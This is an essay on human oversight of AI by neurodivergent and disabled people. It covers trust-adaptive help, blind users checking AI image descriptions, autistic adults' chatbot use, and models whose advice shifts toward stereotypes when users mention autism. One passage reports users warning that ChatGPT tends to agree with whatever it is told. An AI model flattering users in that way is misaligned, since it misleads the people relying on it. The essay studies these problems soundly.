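If people differ this much, software could try to give each person help that suits them. Researchers have tested this mostly with explanations. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) examined a tutoring program that explains why it gives a student a particular hint. Students with low need for cognition paid less attention to the explanations. The paper recommends encouraging students who are less conscientious or who read well to open the explanations. It also raises the possibility that the explanations harm students who are highly conscientious or who read poorly, because they contain so much text. One solution it considers is discouraging these students from opening them.

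Steering slow readers away from explanations would be a mistake in oversight, though it might be reasonable in a tutoring program, where the explanation is an extra. An overseer who reads slowly needs to know why the AI reached its conclusion as much as anyone else does, and would find it harder to notice a bad reason if steered away from the explanation. The paper's alternative, making the explanations useful for such readers, is better.

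*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) continued this work by matching the tutor's explanations to students' conscientiousness and need for cognition. It counted only two other works that had designed and tested personalised explanations of an AI's behaviour.

Designers can also easily personalise for the wrong goal. In *The Drawback of Insight* (2024), 224 people used a simulated AI classifier that offered a meaningful explanation, an empty one or none. People who were uncomfortable with technology, and those high in neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions), preferred no explanation. The study compared how often people agreed with the classifier, but agreement is good only when the classifier is right. A company that dropped explanations for anxious users might please them and raise their agreement while making them worse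 overseers.

### Help that adapts to momentary trust

Unlike stable traits, a person's trust in an AI can change within minutes. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) built help that responds to these changes. Graduates answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictional patients. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

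Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These rates cover only cases in which the doctor and the AI had at first disagreed.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. They simulated the AI in most of the experiments, but in one they used a real language model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group. At moments of low trust, under-reliance was 65.1% without adaptive help and 44.4% with it. At moments of high trust, over-reliance was 56.4% without adaptive help and 42.4% with it. Final answers at these moments were correct 58.4% of the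 time without adaptive help and 67.8% of the time with it.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. The help can change how much people trust the AI, so the two groups' moments of low trust may have come from different kinds of people. Still, adaptive help improved results in nearly all of the experiments, including those with doctors.

When the AI always gave reasons for its answer, doctors' decisions became less accurate. Forcing people to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did little to help people whose trust was low. These findings support using forcing functions only when someone is likely to accept advice too easily, which would also spare overseers most of the interruptions.

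In one way, this approach suits neurodivergent overseers well, since it requires neither a diagnosis nor a personality test. But it assumes that people who trust AI more also rely on it more, which isn't always true. The computer science students who distrusted AI but relied on it heavily needed reasons to doubt its answers, and this approach would have given them more reasons to accept them. In the tank experiment, students with good and poor attentional control reported similar trust, so software that adapted to trust alone would have treated them the same, even though they used the alerts very differently.

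The software also needs an estimate of how much the person trusts it. Asking after every decision would be tiresome in a real job, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of each session. Their five methods had F1 scores of at most 0.5. F1 combines the share of high- or low-trust moments that a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct, so a score of 0.5 can mean that it misses half of those moments and that half of its detections are wrong. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which overseers rarely do.

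### One design, a choice of settings or automatic adaptation

A designer who accepts that people differ can still give everyone the same interface, which requires no personal data and is easy to test and explain. But it disadvantages the same people every time, so an overseer whom the pause distracts will be distracted all day. A single design also has to suit very different settings. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes Riva's view that professionals in fields such as healthcare may tolerate steps that slow them down, while consumers usually abandon systems that demand much thought. A person checking a chatbot's medical advice at home could switch to a less demanding chatbot.

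Letting users choose their settings seems more respectful, and it can be very private if the settings stay on the user's own device. But people often choose badly. When the AI was wrong in the meal experiment, people did worst with the versions they liked best. The operators who chose their own level of automation did no better than those with a fixed level. People who need help also may not ask for it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that when advice was available on request, people with high need for cognition were more than twice as likely to ask for it as those with low need for cognition.

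Choice also helped the eight university tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. They found the work repetitive, and a filter that let them choose which conversations to concentrate on made it more stimulating. This might be especially valuable to someone whose attention depends on interest. But interest is a poor guide to where the errors are. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier workshops in which people overseeing an AI that graded tests found it frustrating to check every one. They felt better about approaches that included concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but if everyone did that, nobody would check the difficult ones.

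With automatic adaptation, the software chooses. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues trained a program on 142 people's decisions about which exercises would suit an invented person. For each decision, the program could offer no help, an explanation alone, a suggestion with an explanation, or help on request. It learned to maximise

$$r = (1-\lambda)p + \lambda d$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person's current answer is right, and $d$ is 1 if the person later answers a question on the same topic correctly without help. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 makes the program care only about accuracy now, and setting it to 1 makes it care only about what the person learns.

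In a test with 316 new people, the version trained for accuracy beat an interface that always showed a suggestion with an explanation, for people with high and low need for cognition alike. People with high need for cognition reached 75% accuracy with its help, compared with 59% on their own and 71.4% for the AI alone. The accuracy version again did best in a second experiment with 964 people.

This is the strongest evidence for automatic adaptation, but it has a large flaw. The program had information on whether each of the AI's suggestions was right and mostly withheld the wrong ones, which Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A system that could identify its own wrong suggestions would have little need of an overseer. Need for cognition also mattered less than the design might suggest, because the best kinds of help differed significantly between high and low scorers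 for learning but not for accuracy.

A simple calculation shows how good the sorting has to be. Suppose a pause raises the share of errors caught by 10 percentage points for 80% of overseers and lowers it by 15 points for the other 20%. Giving the pause to everyone raises the average by $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 15 = 5$ points. If a system assigns the right setting to a share $q$ of each group, the average gain is

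$$0.8 \times 10q - 0.2 \times 15(1-q) = 11q - 3$$

This exceeds 5 only if $q$ is above 73%. At 75%, adaptation raises the average by 5.25 points, which is hardly worth the effort. But only a quarter of the people whom the pause harms would get it, instead of all of them, so the main benefit of adaptation may be fairness. The same calculation applies when users choose for themselves, with $q$ as the share who choose well.

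Sorting people automatically poses the greatest privacy risk. *Toward Personalized XAI* notes that software can detect some personality traits and cognitive abilities from the way a person uses it. An employer could then learn, or wrongly infer, that someone has ADHD, even if that person had chosen not to disclose it. A system trained on typical users could also misread others, for instance by treating a slow reader's pause as doubt. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that someone could use a model of users' trust to manipulate them, and recommend telling users that the AI is estimating their trust. A company that sells something through its chatbot, for example, could make offers when a user's trust is highest.

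An employer can avoid much of this by letting overseers choose only some of the features. They can safely choose text size, spacing and whether the software reads explanations aloud, because these affect how easily they can check the advice, not whether they have to. But the people who need forcing functions may be the first to switch them off, so the employer could set these, like levels of automation, according to how well each person catches planted errors. Some people will resent having their performance monitored, but the employer won't have to guess how their minds work.

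## Blind users checking image descriptions written by AI

Making people stop and think helps only if they can then find out whether the AI is right. A blind person who asks an app what is in a photo often can't. Studies of blind users show what happens when a design assumes a check that the user can't make, although blindness is not a cognitive profile. They suggest that how much people rely on AI depends largely on the time, effort or outside help they need to check its output, and less on how credulous they are. The same may be true of people with cognitive disabilities, but these studies didn't test that.

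### Trust in early captions

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) studied captions from a Microsoft program far less accurate than current AI. They first observed six blind people reading 14 tweets, each with a picture and an automatic caption. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned the participants about errors, and captions came with notes on the program's confidence in them.

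Participants still believed many of the wrong captions. When a caption didn't fit its tweet, they tended to invent a story to connect the two. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged people to prove wrong anyone who said "our best days are behind us". The picture showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the caption tentatively described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman suggested the skateboarder was an old man. She had said she only half trusted captions and wouldn't share a picture until her daughter had looked at it, but she admitted she would probably have shared this one. Another participant said, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference."

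MacLeod and colleagues then tested the wording of captions on 100 blind or visually impaired people, who each read ten tweets. Some were told how likely the program was to be right (for example, an 80% chance of a cat on a counter), and others how likely it was to be wrong (a 20% chance). Half the versions used numbers and half used words.

Emphasising the chance of error made people trust ill-fitting captions slightly less (1.8 compared with 2.0 on a three-point scale). This difference is less certain than the published p-value of below 0.01 implies, because the test seems to have treated each person's four ratings as if they came from four people. Overall trust averaged 3.9 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the wordings. Wordings that used numbers worked no better or worse than those that used only words.

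MacLeod and colleagues recommend emphasising the chance of error, which seems sensible, but wording based on the program's confidence can't warn readers when that confidence is wrongly high. The program gave a 98% chance that an alligator on a golf course was a horse. People who read about the chance of error also found captions that fitted their tweets slightly more helpful. The researchers call this ideal, but two of the four captions that fitted were wrong. One described otters as a bear, and the other pasta with pesto as food with broccoli. Both mistakes were plausible, so a reader who couldn't see the pictures had no reason to suspect them.

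The experiment had no sighted comparison group, so it can't show that blind people are unusually trusting, and in some situations they clearly aren't. *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (Zhao et al., 2018) found that people with visual impairments did not fully trust automatic descriptions of photos they might post on Facebook. Most asked sighted people to check, and some compared the description with their memory of the photo. They had more at stake than someone browsing a stranger's tweets, and they already knew roughly what the picture should show.

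### How people check newer AI

Newer AI makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes can be harder to notice. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind or low-vision people an app for two weeks in late 2024 that used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to describe their photos and answer questions about them. About 92% of the initial descriptions contained no errors. However, when participants asked questions that the photo could answer, the app gave false information 22.2% of the time. For questions about text, the figure was 34.6%, and the mistakes included wrong cooking times and medicine doses.

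Participants rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and only 26 of their 446 ratings were in the lowest two categories. These low ratings typically came when the app was wrong and the person could find out at once, by acting on the answer or asking someone. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould. The app's answer was no, but a friend nearby could see some. Without the friend, he might have rated the same answer as trustworthy. The ratings therefore reflect how often people discovered mistakes as well as how often the app made them.

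Blind users do become sceptical when mistakes are frequent enough to notice. In an earlier diary study by some of the same researchers, an older program described only 32% of scenes the way a person would, and users' trust averaged 2.43 out of 4.

Many blind people have become skilled at checking AI descriptions. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 26 blind people, who described shaking cans to hear what was inside and feeling a shirt's fabric to confirm its colour. One asked an app for an office phone's extension number, then rang the number and reached a school counsellor instead. Another knew an app was wrong about the drinks in a familiar bar because it listed brands the bar didn't sell. *More Than Just Access* (2026) also reports that checking was easiest for people who already knew something about the content.

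When these methods fail, people look for a second source. Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees asked sighted people about important matters, or tried another app. This doesn't always settle the question. One person used two apps, one of which described a clock and the other a hat, and still didn't know what was in the room.

Some checks take a blind person much longer than a sighted person. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a user who told ChatGPT that they were blind, asked how to share a spreadsheet, and was told to click a green button. A sighted person can often see immediately that a button doesn't exist, but someone using a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud, may have to go through the whole interface to be sure.

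Asking the same AI again is easy but unreliable. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study, the app correctly answered 68.3% of questions that asked it to confirm something about a photo. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees asked whether the "hiking pole" in a description was really a white cane, and the AI still described it as a hiking pole. Even reporting a mistake could be difficult. *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (Adnin and Das, 2024) found that ChatGPT's button for marking a bad answer had no label for screen readers.

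### When a check is worth making

The 19 blind people Adnin and Das interviewed decided whether to check by considering the context, the stakes, how easily they could verify the answer and how believable it was. A simple calculation shows why this is reasonable. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, $h$ the harm from acting on a mistake, and $v$ the verification cost. If checking always reveals a mistake, it is worthwhile when

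$$p \times h > v$$

Suppose an app reads out appointment times from letters and gets 2% of them wrong, and each wrong time causes an hour of trouble. Someone who never checks then loses an average of 1.2 minutes per letter. Checking is worthwhile for a sighted person, who can look at the letter in a few seconds, but not for a blind person who needs ten minutes to reach a sighted helper. The sighted person therefore catches all of the app's mistakes and the blind person catches none, even though they trust it equally.

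The blind person should still call the helper if a mistake would make them miss a flight and lose ten hours, because not checking would then waste 12 minutes on average. They should also call if the app gives the appointment time as 3 a.m., because it is then much more likely to be wrong. The mistakes they don't catch will therefore be plausible ones about minor matters.

More accurate AI can make this worse. If the app got the time wrong in 20% of letters, it would be worth the blind person's time to check every letter, and they would catch all 200 mistakes in 1,000 letters. With the better app, they skip the checks and miss all 20 mistakes. They are still better off, because they lose 20 hours to mistakes instead of spending 167 hours on checks. But when an overseer skips a check, the harm often falls on someone else, such as a patient. Overseers who consider only their own time will check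 too little, and those for whom checking takes longest will stop first.

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) reports an experiment that fits this account. Twelve blind or low-vision people used a phone app at home to identify 15 groceries, twice each. The app was right about 76% of the time. On average, each person accepted 3.7 of 6.9 wrong answers (an over-reliance rate of about 54%) and rejected 0.8 of about 23 right ones (an under-reliance rate of about 4%). Like Ben in the earlier example, they wanted strong evidence before rejecting an answer (their criterion, calculated from these averages, was about 0.9).

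Hong and Kacorri attribute the low catch rate to products that feel alike. People can tell a can from a box by touch, but not Coca-Cola from Diet Coke. A little practice didn't help participants catch more errors on the second attempt. Mistakes had no consequences for them, so they might check more carefully if the package contained medicine.

The effort of checking explains why the woman reading Clinton's tweet didn't verify the caption, but not why she made up an old skateboarder instead of doubting it. Perhaps inventing a story let her make some sense of the picture, which doubting the caption would not have done.

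*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Xu et al., 2024) provides some evidence against the account that only access to the image matters. Blind and sighted people rated answers to questions about photos, with and without access to the image. Blind raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did, and sighted people's ratings without the image were a poor substitute for blind people's. If only access mattered, the two groups should have agreed when neither had it. Sighted people may be better at guessing what a photo is likely to show, which is itself an easy way to check an answer, or the blind raters may have been more trusting. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

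### Showing where the AI might be wrong

A designer could try to make checking easier by displaying the AI's confidence, but Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about its value. Some thought a low rating would save time because they would know when to ask for help. Others didn't want more information to listen to, and one doubted an AI could measure its own accuracy. One person wanted the app to mark which part of a document was uncertain. This seems more useful than a single rating for the whole page, because a helper could read one line instead of everything.

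Many blind people already compare image descriptions from different apps, and another option is to automate that comparison. For *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) collected nine descriptions of each image, three each from OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models. Fifteen blind people received either a single description, all nine, or a combined version that showed where the nine agreed and disagreed. They had up to four minutes per image to name anything that seemed unreliable. The table gives totals for all participants and leaves out objections to matters of opinion.

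| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or speculative claims flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average rated reliability (out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

People flagged many more bad claims when they could compare descriptions. They also flagged more sound claims, but these made up about 13% of all flags with the combined version, compared with 22% with a single description. With only one description, people looked for missing detail or hesitant language. One participant considered a description of a graph very reliable because it contained no hedging, although the graph was one of the images that produced the most factual errors.

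The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one, so there was more to find, and Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the mistakes people caught. They also chose difficult images. With easy images, the same display might make people doubt good descriptions. One participant rejected a correct statement about Romania because it appeared in only some of the models' descriptions.

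As with human reviewers, comparing models also fails when they all make the same mistake, as they might with a blurred label. One participant felt "pretty secure" about anything the models agreed on, so a shared mistake could be more convincing than one made by a single model. Users also had to trust the combined version, which another AI model wrote.

A different approach is to let people explore the image. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites ImageExplorer, a system in which blind people examined an image by touch in several layers instead of only hearing a caption. They became more sceptical of the AI's errors.

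### From blindness to cognitive disability

Unlike a blind person checking an image description, someone with dyslexia can usually see the evidence, but may need much longer to read it. Someone with an intellectual disability may find it hard to compare a document with an AI's account of it. Checking takes a lot of effort for both groups, so they will probably also accept plausible mistakes when little seems to be at stake. Some will have nobody they trust to check for them, a problem that also affects some autistic people.

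A blind person knows that they haven't seen the picture, but someone who reads a document and overlooks a discrepancy may believe that they have checked it properly. If they find only half of the mistakes and think they have found them all, they may end up more confident in a wrong answer than if they hadn't checked. Studies of blind users could therefore underestimate the problem.

A design that helps blind users could also create new difficulties. Most participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment found the list of nine descriptions too much to process, partly because they had to remember each one while listening to the next. This would be even harder for someone with a poor working memory. The combined version gives users less to remember, but some participants found its detail overwhelming too.

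Research on explainable AI, which tries to show people why a system produced a particular output, offers little help so far. *The Perceptual Gap* (2026) notes that only a small fraction of this research tests explanations on users, and that work on sensory disabilities is rarer still. *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) also found little research on accessibility, and most techniques it reviewed rely on visual explanations, such as heatmaps showing which parts of an image most influenced the AI. The survey focused on sight loss, so it offers little evidence on how well explanations work for people with cognitive disabilities.

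*Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of research in the neighbouring field of human-robot interaction, found that only 18.1% of studies reported whether participants had disabilities. Thirteen studies deliberately excluded people with certain disabilities or neurodivergent people. Even accessibility studies are usually small. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021) found that the field's user studies from 1994 to 2019 had a median of 18 participants. That is enough to discover that a design has a problem, but rarely enough to compare how it affects different kinds of user.

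Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) looked beyond blindness in *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, holding seven focus groups with 20 people who had various disabilities. But focus groups collect opinions and experiences, so they can't show how many of an AI's mistakes people catch.

In its guidance on cognitive accessibility, the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, advises designers to use clear language, avoid making people rely on memory, and help them prevent and correct mistakes. Clear language makes an AI's answer easier to understand, but not necessarily easier to check. Suppose an app turns a complicated letter about disability benefits into three simple sentences, one of which gives the wrong deadline. To notice the mistake, the user would have to read the original letter, which they were using the app to avoid. The app could reduce this work by placing the letter's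 own sentence about the deadline next to the simplified one, so that the user only has to compare those two sentences, and by offering to read both aloud.

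## Autistic adults taking advice from chatbots

Many autistic adults ask chatbots for advice on things like how to deal with a colleague. This advice is even harder to check than a simplified letter, because there is no original to compare it with. Nobody seems to have measured whether autistic adults accept more of a chatbot's mistakes than other people do, and laboratory research on trust and belief gives reasons to expect more, fewer or about the same. There is better evidence for another problem. Several chatbots changed their advice considerably once a user mentioned being autistic.

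### What laboratory research predicts

People judge how trustworthy a stranger is within a tenth of a second of seeing their face, and the judgment isn't very accurate. Men with more autistic traits seem to act on it less. In *Should I Trust You?*, 46 young neurotypical men played an investment game. On each turn, the player received $10 of virtual money and chose how much to give to a partner, who was really a computer program with a photograph of a face. The gift quadrupled, and the partner either returned half of it or kept everything. Two of the four partners looked trustworthy and two didn't, but their looks didn't predict how they behaved.

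Players gave an average of $5.97 to partners who looked trustworthy and $3.33 to those who didn't, before knowing how either would behave. This difference was smaller among men who scored higher on a 50-item questionnaire about autistic traits (a correlation of −0.32). These men rated faces much as others did, so they apparently formed the same impressions but used them less. The correlation was strongest for questions about attention to detail. An earlier experiment had found the same pattern in autistic boys.

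As the game went on, players learned to give more to partners who had treated them fairly. Autistic traits made no significant difference to this, and the paper concludes that men with more autistic traits decided just as rationally as the others. That is plausible but not certain, because the correlation was −0.19 and, with only 46 players, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.11.

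A chatbot usually has no face, but its fluent, polite manner is also a poor guide to whether it is right. If people with more autistic traits pay less attention to such signals, they should be harder to mislead. However, written advice is very different from photographs of strangers, so evidence from the photographs may not apply to it.

Research on anthropomorphism, the attribution of human thoughts and feelings to non-human things, suggests the opposite. *Autistic traits and loneliness in autism* (Caruana, White and Remington, 2021) analysed questionnaires from 870 people, 281 of whom had an autism diagnosis. The autistic group reported anthropomorphising more as adults than the 484 people with no psychiatric or neurological diagnosis, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Across the whole sample, people with more autistic traits also tended to anthropomorphise more (a correlation of 0.28).

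The evidence for this trend is much weaker among people without a diagnosis. Their total anthropomorphism scores correlated at 0.20 with autistic traits, but the two halves of the questionnaire each had correlations close to zero. The published averages for the total are also lower than those for the childhood half alone, so some scores may be mislabelled. The difference between the autistic and undiagnosed groups appears on every version of the score, so it doesn't depend on the labels.

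In a follow-up with about 90 autistic adults, Caruana and colleagues found that lonelier people had somewhat stronger adult habits of anthropomorphising (a correlation of 0.24), but loneliness was not significantly linked to the total anthropomorphism score. Loneliness might lead people to look for company in objects, although a correlation can't show that. A lonely person who sees a chatbot as a companion may be reluctant to doubt it. However, *I Hadn't Thought About That* cites several studies in which autistic people preferred robots and chatbots that were less like humans. Both findings could be true, since a person can imagine that a machine has feelings without wanting it to chat like a friend.

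Research on misinformation is closer to a chatbot user's situation, because the user has to notice a false claim from its content. *People with autistic traits are more likely to engage with misinformation* (Georgiou, Balzan and colleagues, 2024) found that people with more autistic traits engaged more with false claims and conspiracy theories in a simulated social media feed. *Individual differences in detecting and sharing misinformation* (Buchanan, Maras and Dando, 2024) compared people with and without an autism diagnosis in two studies, of 451 and 676 people. Autistic people were generally no worse at telling true information from false, but were more likely to report having shared false political information.

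If autistic people share more false claims but are no worse at recognising them, a test of recognition alone would miss the problem, just as a questionnaire about trust can wrongly predict how much people rely on AI. But Buchanan and colleagues used people's own reports of what they had shared, and autistic participants may have been more candid.

### The dispute over reasoning

Some psychologists think autistic people reason with less bias than non-autistic people. *Conspiracy mentality in autistic and non-autistic individuals* (Roels, Begeer and colleagues, 2024) cites three studies in which autistic people relied less on intuition and more on deliberate analysis. This should help an overseer, because a chatbot's plausible mistake is most dangerous to someone who goes with their first impression.

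Georgiou, Delfabbro and colleagues (2026) argue in *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis* that systemising, the drive to find the rules behind events, can also mislead people. A person who systemises strongly may find it hard to accept that something happened by chance, and a conspiracy theory offers a rule that explains it. Among 412 people from the general population, the researchers identified a group of 59 with very high systemising scores. This group did about as well on a test of scientific reasoning as a group of 122 with lower scores, but agreed with an average of 6.4 out of 15 conspiracy statements, compared with 4.2.

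The researchers also tested how people respond to evidence against a belief. Participants read, for example, that Jenny can't fall asleep, and rated several explanations, including that she is nervous about an exam. Further sentences made clear that she is excited about Christmas. People who changed their ratings too little tended to believe more conspiracy theories. An overseer has to make a similar adjustment when new evidence contradicts an AI's answer that seemed reasonable at first.

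The correlation between systemising and conspiracy beliefs was weaker, at 0.10, in a second sample of 145 people with an autism diagnosis. Georgiou and colleagues mark it as statistically significant, but a correlation of that size in 145 people has a p-value of about 0.22. They also report that autistic traits were associated with conspiracy beliefs only among people who systemised more, which may matter but needs to be replicated in a larger sample.

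In a much larger study, Roels and colleagues compared 682 Dutch adults who had a clinical autism diagnosis with 4,358 other Dutch adults. On a 1-to-11 scale of general tendency to suspect conspiracies, the autistic group averaged 4.66 and the others 4.70. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call small. This is good evidence that autistic people as a group are neither more nor less inclined to suspect conspiracies, whatever the correlations with autistic traits in other samples.

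A person who suspects conspiracies won't necessarily believe a chatbot, and a very suspicious person might reject its correct answers. Autistic employees' modesty about their puzzle scores could also either increase or decrease their reliance on a chatbot. This research gives designers no sound reason to expect autistic users to rely too much on chatbots, or to rule it out.

### What people use chatbots for

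Autistic people use chatbots for much more than looking up facts. *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,653 posts and comments from Reddit communities for autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety, written between late 2022 and early 2024. It identified 20 uses, including organising work, getting support between therapy sessions and finding the right tone for a message. Some people wanted someone to talk to who wouldn't judge them.

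Some users complained that the chatbot's answers were too neurotypical, so they rewrote their prompts and shared the ones that worked. This is a kind of oversight, since they noticed and corrected answers that didn't suit them, but an answer that suits someone can still be wrong. Other users worried that they or others would depend too much on AI or lose touch with people.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focused on autism in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, collecting 3,984 posts about ChatGPT from Reddit, X and Tumblr. One person who felt overwhelmed at a public swimming pool typed a short plea for help to ChatGPT and found the reply useful. Others used it to get started on a task when they felt stuck, or to work out whether a message was manipulative. One said it had turned an angry complaint to a colleague into a calm request.

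The same help made some people uneasy. One user relied on ChatGPT so heavily that they couldn't send an email without it, and called this the "ultimate masking". Masking means hiding autistic traits to fit in, which many autistic people find exhausting. Some people warned others that ChatGPT tends to agree with whatever it is told. Others refused to use it at all because of its effects on the environment or on artists.

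Ma and colleagues sorted the benefits into 239 categories and the risks into 50, but the number of categories doesn't measure how often ChatGPT helped or harmed anyone. Posts are also a poor way to find over-reliance, because people can describe mistakes they caught and habits that worry them, but they can't report a wrong answer if they never learned it was wrong.

### GPT-4 against a disguised human

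In *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), 11 autistic workers aged 20 to 50 asked two online advisers about their own difficulties with communication at work. One adviser was a chatbot running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The other was a graduate student with three years of work experience who had consulted a specialist about how to support a neurodivergent colleague. To make the workers feel free to criticise, the researchers led them to believe that both advisers were chatbots. Each worker had two conversations of up to ten minutes with each adviser.

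| Average rating out of 7 | GPT-4 | Disguised human |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| Understanding of the worker | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Willingness to use it again | 6.00 | 4.35 |
| Dependability | 5.55 | 4.40 |

Nine of the 11 workers preferred GPT-4 overall. At first it gave somewhat faster and longer answers than the student, so for the last five workers the researchers delayed its replies and kept them to a similar length. These workers still rated GPT-4 higher than the student.

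Much of what people liked had little to do with the quality of the advice. Nine mentioned the clear layout, with its lists and steps, and six mentioned privacy. When a question lacked detail, the student often asked for more information, while GPT-4 made assumptions and answered immediately. Seven workers found the student's questions off-putting, although four worried that GPT-4's assumptions made its advice less likely to apply to them. GPT-4 may therefore have been popular partly because it didn't ask questions that would have improved its advice.

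Since the workers thought both advisers were machines, the result doesn't show that they prefer machines to people. The title's quotation could also mislead, because the worker who called the chatbot "the only thing I can trust" was comparing it with her workplace. She explained that not every company is inclusive. Five of the 11 workers said they had nobody to rely on for advice about communication at work. One described her husband's reactions as hurtful and no longer asked him.

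Afterwards, a counsellor who coaches neurodivergent job-seekers read the conversations. She thought much of GPT-4's advice resembled her own and praised its suggestion that a worker in conflict with a supervisor keep written records. But she found other answers misleading. Telling someone to be approachable doesn't explain what to do, and a neurotypical person might take it to mean making eye contact and laughing at jokes. Encouraging people to embrace their unique qualities could backfire for those whose differences had already caused them trouble at work. GPT-4's advice also tended to depend on difficult conversations going well, which would leave a worker unprepared if a manager refused a request.

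### Whether the workers trusted GPT-4 too much

The study can't show that these workers over-trusted the chatbot, even though they rated it as dependable and an expert had doubts. Jang and colleagues didn't score individual answers as right or wrong, or record which suggestions the workers followed. A worker could have rated GPT-4 six out of seven for helpfulness without following any of its advice about small talk.

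The study also had no comparison group of non-autistic workers, who might like fast, well-organised answers just as much. The recruitment notices mentioned chatbots similar to ChatGPT, so they may have attracted people who were already curious about them. The criticisms came from one coach, whose job includes helping clients meet employers' expectations. The workers wanted an adviser who understood their point of view, so they may have judged the same answers by a different standard. The coach's reported criticisms concern GPT-4, so they don't show whether the student's advice was any better.

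The interviews show why these workers might rely heavily on a chatbot without being credulous. The obvious way to check advice about a colleague is to ask another colleague, a friend or a relative, but several of the workers had found this painful, and asking risks being judged. As with the blind person who needs ten minutes to reach a helper, it can be reasonable to skip the check unless a mistake would do serious harm. They could instead test the advice by following it, but if it was bad, they would find out only by suffering the consequences.

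A better test would use questions with definite answers. Researchers could ask autistic and non-autistic workers to use a chatbot for help requesting an accommodation, and plant errors in some of its replies, such as a false statement about what the law allows an employer to refuse. They could then record which true and false statements each person accepted, checked or rejected. If autistic workers checked less, the researchers could offer half of them a private human adviser to find out whether they had checked less because asking someone was difficult.

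### How advice changes when a user mentions autism

Such a test would give every participant the same errors, although chatbots give different people different advice. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, measured how much that advice changes when a user mentions being autistic. They started with 12 common stereotypes, such as that autistic people are introverted, dangerous or uninterested in romance, and wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options for each. In one, a person who feels drained after work asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or politely decline.

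Six language models then each rewrote every dilemma in 20 ways, making 120 versions of each. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered every version ten times under four conditions. The user either said nothing about themselves, said they were autistic, claimed the stereotypical trait (such as introversion) or claimed its opposite. This produced about 345,000 answers.

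The researchers measured the effect of mentioning autism as

$$\Delta = \frac{|P_A - P_N|}{\max(P_A, P_N)}$$

where $P_A$ is how often a model recommended an option to users who said they were autistic, and $P_N$ is how often it recommended the same option to users who said nothing. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised 74.4% of the autistic users to decline social invitations, but only 15.5% of the others, so its gap was $(74.4 - 15.5)/74.4 \approx 0.79$.

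| Dilemma | Advice that became more common | Largest gap | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social invitation | Decline | 0.79 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 6 of 6 |
| Familiar or new choice | Stay with the familiar | 0.73 (DeepSeek-V3) | 6 of 6 |
| Going on a date | Stay at home | 0.40 (Llama 4 Scout) | 5 of 6 |
| Confronting someone | Let it go | 0.20 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 5 of 6 |

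On average, the models were about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining an invitation if the user mentioned autism. This ratio doesn't show how many people would get different advice, since a rise from 1% to 2% is a doubling, just like a rise from 40% to 80%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the absolute change was also large, with 59 more users in every 100 who would be advised to decline.

Mentioning autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, but had almost no effect on dilemmas about low intelligence, honesty or meanness.

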